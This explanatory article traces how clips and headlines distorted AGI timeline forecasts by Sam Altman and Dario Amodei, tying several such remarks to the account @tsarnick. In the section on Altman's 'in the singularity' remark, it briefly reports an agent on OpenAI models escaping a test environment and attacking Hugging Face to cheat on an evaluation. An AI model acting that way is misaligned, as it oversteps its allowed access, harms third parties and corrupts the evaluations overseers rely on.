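# Tsarathustra's Clips of AI Lab Leaders on When AGI Will Arrive and What It Will Do

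## The account, and how a clip becomes a headline

Tsarathustra (@tsarnick) is an account on the social network X that posts short video clips of interviews and talks by people who lead or work in artificial intelligence. Such clips are one of the main ways that forecasts by a few lab heads reach the public. The four who matter most here are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. All four have said when they expect machines to equal or overtake human intelligence, and what they think will happen then.

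The account was active by November 2024, when the technology site Windows Central credited it for a remark by Altman. Windows Central did not give the account's follower count or starting date, so the size of its audience at the time is unclear.

A clip is a short video excerpt posted on social media, usually under a one-sentence caption that summarizes it. A credit is a published statement that a writer found a remark through a named account, such as "via @tsarnick on X". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though speakers set different thresholds. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) requires human-level performance on every cognitive task that people can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans around "Exceptional AGI", a system at least as good as the 99th percentile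 of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when one of these will arrive. In the 2010s the median AI researcher expected AGI in the second half of this century, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Estimates have since moved much earlier. Google DeepMind calls a timeline "short" if it has Exceptional AGI arriving before the end of this decade. In June 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported a forecast from Altman that is close to that cutoff.

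### From interview to headline

An interviewer talks to the head of an AI lab for forty minutes or several hours, and the forecast takes up a minute or two. Somebody cuts out that passage and posts it. If the clip starts with the answer, viewers don't hear the question, which can change what the answer means. For example, "five years" is a forecast if the interviewer asked when AGI will come, but if the question was what the world will look like in five years, the interviewer chose the number.

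The caption comes next. It is one sentence with room for a name, a date and a claim, so the hedge is usually the first thing cut. Reposts then carry the caption to people who may never play the video. A reporter who sees the post writes an article, and an editor adds a headline, which is a second one-sentence summary. Other reporters work from that article, and by then nobody in the chain needs to have heard the recording.

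Reporting can drop a hedge even when no clip is involved. In September 2024 Altman published an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, in which he wrote, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer. Fortune (2024) kept that second hedge and calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is just short of fourteen. That autumn, Windows Central wrote that Altman had indicated superintelligence was "a few thousand days away". This left out both hedges, and with them most of the uncertainty in his original statement.

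Most lists of AGI forecasts leave out the definitions behind them. Two people can give dates years apart without disagreeing, if one means a modest kind of AGI and the other a demanding kind. For this reason, Google DeepMind's safety paper fixes a level of capability before it compares forecasts. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) has a table of experts' AGI predictions with a single column for the date. Its entry for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is 2028–2030, sourced to "Various statements (2025)". The paper suggests that the spread of dates probably reflects a lack of agreement about what the words mean. Readers need the original statements to check what Hinton meant, and this citation doesn't identify them.

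Clipping a remark also removes the occasion for it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, competitive pressure and the wish to look like the leader of the race. That is hard to prove for any single remark, and viewers can't even consider it if the clip doesn't show whom the speaker was addressing, or what the company was trying to sell or raise that month.

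### The five years that Altman did not choose

The remark that Windows Central credited to @tsarnick comes from 20VC, a venture capital podcast hosted by Harry Stebbings. Stebbings interviewed Altman at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers, and took questions from the audience. The episode, E1223, is titled "What Startups Will be Steamrolled by OpenAI & Where is Opportunity". Its episode page, 20VC's *Sam Altman* (2024), is dated 4 November 2024 and lists fifteen questions on topics such as chip supply, hiring people under thirty and the cost of entering the market. None is about when AGI will arrive.

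Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'* covered the interview. After the line about a few thousand days, the article reported that Altman now seemed to have a more definite date for AGI, "narrowed down to 5 years (via @tsarnick on X)". As evidence, it quoted his prediction that in five years there would be "an unbelievably rapid rate of improvement in technology itself", people would be remarking that "the AGI moment came and went", and there would be new discoveries in AI and the rest of science.

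A viewer's list of the questions Stebbings asked, dasarpai's *Virtual AMA with Sam Altman by Harry Stebbings*, has 53 entries. Some are duplicates, so the list is a set of paraphrases, not a transcript. None is about when AGI will arrive. One entry, shortly after a question about Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, reads "Can you paint the scenario for OpenAI in five years and ten years?"

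The order matches the recording. Recall's *Sam Altman* (2024) is a machine-made summary with timestamps, and its wording is hard to trust because it garbles the name of OpenAI's o1 model in two different ways. The timestamps are more useful, and they place Altman's praise of Weil at 36:34 and the start of his remarks on the next five years at 37:26. Let's Play Index's *Sam Altman*, a copy of the episode's YouTube description, lists the quick-fire round as starting at 32:35, so the whole passage falls among the short questions at the end of the interview.

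Stebbings chose the five-year timeframe, and Altman's wording also suggests he was describing a future he had been asked about. His answer, as Windows Central quoted it, begins "I think in 5 years, it looks like".

The forecast does come from Altman, though. He predicted that people in late 2029 will be saying the AGI moment came and went, which commits him to AGI arriving before then. One of the article's summary points is that OpenAI might reach AGI "within the next 5 years". This is a reasonable inference, except that Altman doesn't name OpenAI as the company in the quoted answer. But "narrowed down to 5 years" turns an outer limit into a date. On Altman's answer, AGI could arrive in 2026 and still have "come and gone" by the end of the period.

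The five-year figure also could not have narrowed the estimate in Altman's essay, because the essay's few thousand days were for superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI. Altman had already given a five-year figure for AGI. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* quotes him from early 2024: "AGI will be a reality in 5 years, give or take". Someone who had followed him closely would probably have guessed late 2029 as an outer limit before the podcast came out. The headline's number roughly matched his views, but the headline was wrong about what he had told Stebbings.

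He did not define AGI in the passage Windows Central quoted. An "AGI moment" that people look back on could be a company's announcement, a test result or a change in what machines can do at work.

### "Surprisingly little"

The second half of the answer drew as much attention as the date. At 37:58, by Recall's timestamps, Altman predicted that society would change "surprisingly little". He compared the arrival of AGI to the passing of the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A machine passes if a person who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a human. Altman argued that five years earlier, most people would have denied that computers were about to pass. Then chatbots more or less did, and the milestone went "whooshing by" while daily life went on much as before. He expected something similar from AGI in the near term.

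Windows Central's text uses "whooshed by" for the Turing test, but its headline applies the phrase to AGI. The headline is a fair summary of Altman's analogy, but it takes a phrase he used about a past event and uses it for one he was predicting.

People are bad at imagining how a long-awaited milestone will feel once it has passed, which supports the analogy with the Turing test. But the Turing test measures whether a machine can imitate a person in conversation, and nobody's job depends on the result. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* defines AGI as a system that could do any cognitive task a human can, and therefore expects it to make widespread replacement of human labour possible and to transform the economy. The Turing test milestone passed quietly, but that is weak evidence that the arrival of a system employers could put to work would too. The comparison is more convincing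 if "AGI" means a threshold that companies declare and argue about, with the economic effects arriving some years later.

That seems to be close to what Altman meant. At 38:46, less than a minute after "surprisingly little", he said he expected society to change a great deal in the long term, in ways that are hard to predict. So he was predicting little change at first and a lot later. Windows Central reported the second part near the bottom of its article, but the headline and the summary points at the top include only the first.

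Altman repeated the pattern soon afterwards at The New York Times's DealBook conference. In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath reported Altman's guess that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with little change in the first couple of years and possibly a lot after that. Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier language, in which AGI would "elevate humanity", and concluded that the company's meaning of the term had shifted. This is a useful reading of the 20VC answer too, because a forecast of early AGI with mild effects is easier to hold if the term now means less. The Turing test comparison was still in use a year later, in Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025).

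### The story moves on

Ijaz's *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman Predicts AGI Could Appear Within Five Years*, published on the technology site Wccftech, uses the same podcast quotation as Windows Central and surrounds it with the same material in the same order: a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a $7 trillion estimate for chip plants and data centres, a possible electricity shortage by 2025, and then 20VC. Ijaz does not mention Windows Central, but the overlap is probably not a coincidence.

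In the Wccftech version, Ijaz combined claims from two separate events, a podcast and a Reddit session. *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dates the Reddit session to 31 October 2024. Windows Central had attributed only one claim to that session, that AGI is possible with current hardware, and had taken the five years from the podcast. Ijaz wrote that Altman told Reddit users AGI could arrive within five years on the hardware OpenAI already uses. Neither event, as Windows Central had described them, contains that forecast. Ijaz also left out the Turing test comparison, so readers saw the phrase "surprisingly little" without the reason Altman gave for it.

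Windows Central then returned to the remark in *Sam Altman claims AGI will whoosh by in 5 years*, a headline that pairs Altman with Amodei, who "predicts a 2026 or 2027 breakthrough". Altman had been asked to describe OpenAI's future, but the headline presents his reply as one of two competing dates. The two men were forecasting different things, since Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" and sets his own threshold for it.

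Misreadings like these add to already high expectations of AI, which the speakers sometimes have to address. In January 2025, Altman asked enthusiasts to lower their expectations amid online rumours that OpenAI was on the brink of superintelligence, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Nothing connects those rumours to @tsarnick.

### What ties a remark to the account

A credit to @tsarnick, an embedded copy of the account's post, or a quotation that names the account is evidence that it circulated a remark. A widely shared quotation, a high view count or a cluster of similar headlines shows only that the remark was popular. Ijaz's article quotes the same words from the same interview, but its text doesn't credit the account, so it too is evidence only of the remark's popularity.

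Copies of an article don't count as additional credits, either. Another website carries the text of Windows Central's first article, including "via @tsarnick on X", but the credit comes from the same reporter.

Windows Central's credit shows that its reporter found the 20VC answer through the account, but not how many people saw the post. The article doesn't quote the post's caption, so there isn't enough evidence to blame the account for the headline. Either the caption or the reporter may have first turned a description of the next five years into a date for AGI.

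The link between @tsarnick and the 20VC interview depends on a single parenthetical credit. Other outlets and weekly AI newsletters may contain more such credits, but most retellings of a remark like this one name the speaker and the interview and omit whoever cut the clip. When a clip has no credit, a writer can say only that it "circulated" and, if known, which person or outlet passed it on.

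## Sam Altman: from "AGI in 2025" to a singularity already begun

On 8 November 2024, a few days after the 20VC interview came out, @tsarnick posted another clip of Altman. This time the caption survives, in a post embedded by Futurism. It opens with "Sam Altman says AGI is coming in 2025", and the rest is about Altman expecting a child.

### AGI, or a baby

The exchange comes at the end of an interview with Garry Tan, president of Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman used to run. Tan asked, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" Three transcripts (Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future*, Metacast's *How To Build The Future* and a set of subtitles from VoiceTube) have the same next few words: "AGI? Yeah. Excited for that. What am I excited for?" Altman then talks about the child, which he says he has been more excited for than anything else in his life.

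None of the three transcripts labels the speakers, and all put a question mark after "AGI", so judging by the transcripts alone, Tan could have said it. In *Sam Altman Says the Main Thing He's Excited About Next Year*, the Futurism article that embedded the clip, Al-Sibai attributes the word to Altman and says he answered immediately.

The rest of the interview makes it hard to read Altman's answer as a forecast, though the question "What's to come?" does invite one. Altman had already told Tan that building AGI "will still take a huge amount of work" and that "it'll take a while". When Tan brought up the essay about superintelligence in a few thousand days, Altman called the figure "our hope, our guess". He talked about progress continuing for three, six or nine more years, and said OpenAI might hit an unexpected wall.

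He also described OpenAI's five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators that can do a scientist's work, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. He thought OpenAI had reached the second level that year with its o1 model. He expected the third to come quickly and had recently become more hopeful about the fourth, partly because a startup at a hackathon had used o1 to improve the design of an aircraft wing section. He didn't say which level counts as AGI. If it is the fifth, as Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* assumed, then reaching AGI in 2025 meant climbing three levels in about fourteen months. Altman was certainly optimistic, saying that things would go "a lot faster than people are appreciating", but his answer about 2025 was most likely a light remark about what he was looking forward to.

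The caption turned Altman's remark into a prediction, so this time the error is in the account's own post. Al-Sibai's article calls Altman "almost flippant" but a few paragraphs later refers to his "proclamation about AGI's imminent arrival in 2025". Its headline presents AGI as the main thing he was excited about, although the article quotes him saying it was the baby.

Tom's Guide used almost the same words as the caption in its headline but doesn't credit the account. The body of the article says only that AGI "could be achieved in 2025". A reader noticed the difference and complained about clickbait in the site's forum thread *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* (2024). Tom's Guide also reported that Altman declared AGI to be simply an engineering problem, a phrase that isn't in the transcript. Two weeks later, *Sam Altman AGI Prediction Boldly Claims Machines Will Think Like Us*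 (Robb, 2024) repeated both the date and the engineering claim, so it was probably based on the Tom's Guide article or a shared source. By December, Windows Central's *The safety concerns expressed actually don't come at the AGI moment* described Altman as "seemingly certain" of AGI in 2025, though its next paragraph says he had "vaguely indicated" that it could happen.

### "Will" or "won't"

That Windows Central article covered Altman's next big interview, with Andrew Ross Sorkin at The New York Times's DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024. It quotes Altman as guessing that AGI will come sooner than most people think "and it won't matter much less". Heath's report for The Verge, Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* and the Marketing AI Institute all quote him as saying "it will matter much less".

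The episode page for The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024) has no transcript, so the only evidence for the wording is what reporters wrote down. "Will" is almost certainly right. Three of the four outlets have it, and only "will" fits Altman's next remark, that AGI can get built and "the world mostly goes on". Windows Central also reports in its own summary that Altman expects "surprisingly little" impact, which contradicts its quotation. The same quotation has him treating AGI as a "mile-maker", presumably a mile marker, so the transcription was careless in at least two places.

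The slip reverses the forecast. Altman predicted that AGI would come sooner than most people think and matter much less. With "won't", he would be predicting that AGI will matter about as much as they think.

He also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had raised "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He expected a long period between AGI and superintelligence, with most of the danger coming at the end of it. This was a change for OpenAI, and Beebom contrasted it with a 2023 post in which the company warned that AGI itself would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption".

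Beebom also reported that some analysts suspected Altman of playing down AGI to get out of OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft. Tom's Guide had similarly noted in November that the deal would end once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the company stood to gain from declaring it early. That gave OpenAI an incentive to set a low bar for AGI, but it doesn't show that Altman was insincere about the effects. He had already said on 20VC that they would be mild.

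A bigger problem is that the safety claim is reassuring only if the period between AGI and superintelligence is long. Six months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". If AI can do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, he wrote, progress will be "quite different". In that case the period could be short, and the safety work would have to be nearly finished by the time AGI arrived.

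### Confidence, then "Twitter hype"

In early January 2025 Altman published a blog post, *Reflections*, in which he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to TIME, the traditional understanding was "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In the next sentence Altman made a smaller, nearer-term claim, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and change what companies produce.

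TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* combined the subject of the first sentence, which has no date, with the date in the second, which isn't about AGI. It also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, although the post had presented superintelligence as what OpenAI was turning to next.

In an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek that week, Altman forecast that AGI would arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, as Keegan (2025) reported in *Altman*. That term ends in January 2029, a little before the latest date he had given on 20VC. According to an NDTV column, *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak*, he also admitted that he had once picked 2025, ten years after OpenAI's founding, as the year it would build AGI, and that the choice was "totally random". He is unlikely to have called it random if he had seriously forecast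 AGI for 2025 two months earlier.

Two weeks after the blog post, Altman tried to calm people down. "Twitter hype is out of control again," he wrote on X on 20 January. He said OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

Nolan attributed the excitement to several sources. OpenAI employees, including Altman, had been promoting the company's new reasoning models, and some fans took their teasers as hints that AGI already existed. Then Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, argued that these models could produce the data needed to train stronger ones. He speculated that OpenAI might have reached the point where its AI could improve itself. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, responded to the general mood by saying that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain".

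The rebuke doesn't contradict the blog post, since a company can know how to build something without having built it. But the confidence in *Reflections* came from the chief executive, so it was likely to encourage the rumours. Altman's view was that AGI was a few years off and that OpenAI knew how to build it. A reader who saw only the blog post or only the rebuke would have misunderstood that view.

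### Whooshing by, and gone

In late 2025, soon after OpenAI launched its video app Sora, Altman talked to Ben Horowitz and Erik Torenberg of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's lightly edited transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, includes both Torenberg's question and Altman's answer. Torenberg remarked that people on X seemed less "AGI-pilled" than before, meaning less convinced that AGI was close and would change everything. Some had found GPT-5 disappointing. He asked whether people should expect less or whether this was just the mood on Twitter.

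"A little bit of both," Altman said. AGI would come and "go whooshing by", and the world would not change by "the impossible amount that you would think it should". Horowitz summed this up by saying it wouldn't actually be the singularity, which usually means a point at which AI drives change so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. "It will not," Altman agreed. He thought people adapt faster than they get credit for, and that AGI's arrival would be "more continuous than we thought".

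This passage gives only part of Altman's view. Earlier in the interview, he had predicted that within two years AI models would be "making important discoveries" in science, with a significant effect on the world. His denial of an impossible amount of change therefore still allows for a great deal of it. When Torenberg asked about safety next, Altman said he expected "some really strange or scary moments" and "some really bad stuff". He wanted careful safety testing only for "extremely superhuman" models, which matches what he had told Sorkin about the source of the danger.

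He then spoke of AGI in the past tense on the Big Technology Podcast. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him proposing "that we agree that you know AGI kinda went whooshing by", and adding, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". The article doesn't credit @tsarnick or any other account. Even with its "might", the headline makes the remark sound more like a finding than it was. Altman was suggesting that people stop arguing about a word. He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI has arrived and others don't, and he cited no test that a system had passed.

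### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026 the Relentless podcast released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Rohan Paul posted a clip of the remark, and no evidence connects @tsarnick to it.

News organisations supplied their own interpretations of the singularity. An ABC News headline, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence* (2026), presented it as machines surpassing people. A second ABC article, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026), described it as the point at which AI can improve itself. These claims differ because a system could be better than people at most things and still play no part in building its successor.

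*The Gentle Singularity*, published thirteen months before the July 2026 announcement, explains what Altman means by the word. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he wrote. It happens "bit by bit", along a smooth curve that looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. The essay opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", so the announcement was less of a change than the headlines made it seem. The essay also fits with his agreeing, between the two, that AGI would not be the singularity. Horowitz meant a sudden break, which he called a "Big Bang". Altman was rejecting that idea, and he used "singularity" for a slower change.

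The remark sounded more alarming because it came days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the incident made it easy to see why Altman might have a point. He then asked Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, about the idea.

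Jackson disagreed. He said escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

This is a good objection to treating the break-in as proof, but it is weaker against Altman's view. In the quoted remarks he did not offer the break-in as evidence, and the singularity he describes starts while people are still in control. His version is very hard to test, though, because every new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has begun, as Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected Altman's claim outright in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026).

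### The date and the definition

Altman has consistently predicted that the arrival of very capable AI will not suddenly upend society, both when he said AGI was five years away and when he said it had already arrived. OpenAI's anniversary post *Ten years* (2025) makes the same point, calling a decade "not very long at all" given how slowly societies change. But Altman has never predicted that the total change will be small. *The Gentle Singularity* predicts "whole classes of jobs going away" and gradual changes that look big after a few decades.

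Altman's dates for AGI moved much more, from within five years, to within Trump's term, to already here. Meanwhile, he began predicting more demanding capabilities by the end of the decade. In late 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models able to do things that people cannot, Fortune (2025) reported.

AGI could arrive so early partly because its definition became less demanding. OpenAI's traditional definition required a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In February 2025 Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This version dropped autonomy and replaced "outperforms" with "at human level" and "most" work with "many fields". According to Keegan, Altman had already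 admitted in the January Bloomberg interview to moving the goalposts. On the Big Technology Podcast he went further and said of AGI that "we never defined that", which is hard to reconcile with the definition his company had used for years.

On that podcast, Altman offered a possible definition of superintelligence: a system that would do a better job as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory than any person could, even a person with AI to help. Running a whole organisation had been the fifth level on OpenAI's 2024 scale, which Tom's Guide took to be AGI. By that reading, much of what Altman would once have had to deliver as AGI now counts as superintelligence, so the claim "we built AGIs" does not settle whether his earlier forecasts came true.

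## Dario Amodei: powerful AI by 2026 or 2027

Amodei defined "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, with enough detail for people to check the description against real systems. His predicted dates then circulated without the description, and often without his caveats. Other people and outlets spread the best-known forecasts, and there is no evidence connecting @tsarnick to those forecasts.

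### What counts as powerful AI

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, quoted most of the description in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The podcaster Lex Fridman also went through it with Amodei in an interview, which survives in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. Powerful AI has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
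- It can use whatever a person working remotely can use, such as video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.
- Its developer can run millions of independent copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

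Amodei describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He told Fridman that the term AGI reminded him of the word "supercomputer" in 1995. Computers kept getting faster and eventually sequenced genomes, but ordinary computers never suddenly turned into supercomputers. He said AGI is "a meaningless buzzword" if it means a separate thing that suddenly arrives.

That is a reasonable complaint, but it makes his dates harder to interpret. If progress is a smooth curve, the date depends on how much of the list a system has to satisfy. Greenblatt noted that it is unclear whether Amodei's forecast is for the whole description or for the lower end of a range.

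Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* included both the early date and the caveat in its headline, and noted that Anthropic was looking for new investors at the time.

### "2026 or 2027"

A month later, more than two hours into their interview, Fridman asked Amodei when powerful AI would arrive, "just putting numbers on the table". Amodei said he was "not at all confident". He predicted that if he named 2026 or 2027, people on Twitter would repeat it for two years as his definite view, and whoever cut the clips "will crop out the thing I just said".

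Amodei said models had been at the level of a high school student two years earlier and an undergraduate one year earlier, and were now starting to reach PhD level. He said anyone who eyeballed that rate would expect powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, though he called this method "totally unscientific". He added that developers could run out of data, fail to build big enough computing clusters, or lose their supply of chips if something happened to Taiwan. He didn't "fully believe the straight line extrapolation" and thought a "mild delay" was most likely. He could still imagine worlds where powerful AI took a hundred years, but he thought there were fewer and fewer of them.

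So the famous dates are where a trend line leads, and Amodei's own best guess was somewhat later.

The podcast's own editors were the first to crop the answer. The episode opens with about a minute of highlights, in which Amodei goes through the school levels, says "2026 or 2027" and then jumps to the worlds where it takes a hundred years. The editors cut "totally unscientific", the list of things that could go wrong and the mild delay, so anyone who played only the opening heard a more confident forecast than he gave.

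Retellings on social media were less accurate. *Alex Fridman interviewed Dario Amodei, CEO of Claude*, a summary credited to Ben Averbook on X, gives "Super intelligent AI by 2026-2027" and calls this a conservative estimate, adding that internal data might point to an earlier date. But Amodei had told Fridman that he expected a delay. The summary also misnames Lex Fridman as "Alex" and calls Amodei the CEO of Claude, the chatbot, instead of Anthropic, the company that makes it.

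Anthropic also dropped the hedge in a blog post about the AI policy recommendations it sent the White House in March 2025. The post cited Amodei's essay for the statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, though the essay had said only that it could come that early. The formal submission was more cautious, saying that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood Research compared the different versions of the forecast.

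### Davos, January 2025

Amodei made his next widely repeated forecast in a Wall Street Journal interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* quotes him as saying, "I don't know exactly when it'll come, I don't know if it'll be 2027." He said AI could plausibly take longer than that to become better than almost all humans at almost everything, but probably not "a whole bunch longer". Eventually, he said, it would be better than all humans at everything, "even robotics".

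Amodei described two stages and gave a rough date only for the first. Windows Central's headline moved robotics from the second stage to the first, with a limit of three years. Fanatical Futurist's *Anthropic CEO says AI will surpass all humans by 2027* (2025) combined "all humans" from the second stage with the year 2027 in its headline, although the article quotes Amodei saying he wasn't sure about that year.

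Much of the coverage is based on an Ars Technica report, which gave the timing as "within two to three years". That range isn't in the quoted passage, so it may come from elsewhere in the interview. Slashdot's *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'* drew on the same report and put the date at "Shortly After 2027", which is a fair summary.

### Ninety percent of the code

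In March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, shows that he made his forecast about code while answering a question about jobs. Michael Froman, the council's president, had asked whether AI would help people do more or leave everyone on the sofa collecting a basic income. Using programming as an example, Amodei described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code".

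But Amodei said "the programmer still needs to specify" what the app was for, how it fitted with other code and whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had such work to do. He thought AI would eventually take over those parts too, but he gave no date.

Amodei's forecast was about how much code AI would write, but many people took it to mean that companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers. He wasn't very clear about whose code he meant. The Information restated the forecast as 90% of "all code", which is the natural reading, and noted later that year that the six months were up. He was wrong by that reading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubted the forecast from the start and later in 2025 called it definitively false. He estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all code, and 20 to 25% of the code that went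 into production.

Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction in autumn 2025, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said "on many teams" and "not uniformly". In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt estimated, partly from talking to Anthropic employees, that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The figure was probably closer to 90% if it included single-use scripts, but few people would count those. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

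In June 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That fits Greenblatt's estimate, though "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of productivity. In February 2026, Amodei guessed that coding models sped up work by 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Those gains were small given that some engineers at his company had stopped writing code altogether. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster interviewing him, pointed out that compilers have long written all the code that computers actually run.

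Patel's channel released Amodei's defence as a separate clip, *The AI Coding Prediction Everyone Got Wrong*. Although many listeners had been wrong about jobs, Amodei's date was wrong for most of the world's programmers.

### "Near the end of the exponential"

The title of the full interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, refers to Amodei's view that the climb from high school level to college level to professional work was close to reaching the country of geniuses, though it can sound like a forecast that progress is about to stop. He said he was most surprised by how few people outside the field had noticed.

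Amodei was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years. He attributed half of the remaining doubt to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan, and half to tasks where the AI's success is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He expected AI to succeed at coding from start to finish, which is easier to check, in one or two years. His hunch for the whole country of geniuses was one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing".

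*Dario Amodei WARNS*, a machine-made summary of the interview, reports that he predicts AGI in one to two years "with 90% confidence". This combines the odds from his ten-year forecast with the date from his hunch. The VC Corner's *Dario Amodei Says AGI Is 1-3 Years Away. Here's His Full Breakdown* gives the right range but omits the odds from its headline, so an even chance looks like a firm prediction. Amodei also misremembered his 2024 essay, telling Patel it had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027".

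But Amodei also said, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He added that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy much more computing power if Amodei believed his own forecast. Amodei replied that he was less sure how quickly customers would pay for the technology than how quickly it would arrive. Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year and had reached about $10 billion. If the company committed to a trillion dollars a year of computing on the assumption that this growth would continue, and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thought Anthropic's actions didn't fully reflect its optimism but accepted that some caution was necessary. The spending is therefore weak evidence about what Amodei believes, because a company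 could expect powerful AI in 2027 and still not risk bankruptcy by assuming customers would pay for it that year.

### Always two to three years away?

Critics have pointed out that Amodei said "two or three years" in 2023 and was still saying roughly that in 2025. Cody Fenwick replied that the forecasts were about different things. The 2023 one was for a model that, over an hour of conversation, seemed like "a generally well educated human". Patel, who had asked the 2023 question, told Amodei in 2026 that this forecast had been right. But Patel was unsatisfied, because he had assumed that such a model would also automate much of white-collar work.

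Fenwick's reply deals with 2023, but Amodei has made enough forecasts since then to show whether his predicted date is still moving. In January 2026, days after appearing with Hassabis at Davos, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on the dangers of AI, that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a related passage, including his caveat that continued exponential progress "is not certain".

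| Date | What Amodei said | Implied arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | As early as 2026, or much longer | 2026 at the earliest |
| November 2024 | 2026 or 2027 on trend, probably with a mild delay | 2027 or a little later |
| January 2025 | Perhaps 2027, perhaps somewhat longer (for "almost all humans at almost everything") | 2027 or a little later |
| March 2025 | Two, three or maybe four years, with 70 to 80% confidence | 2027–2029 |
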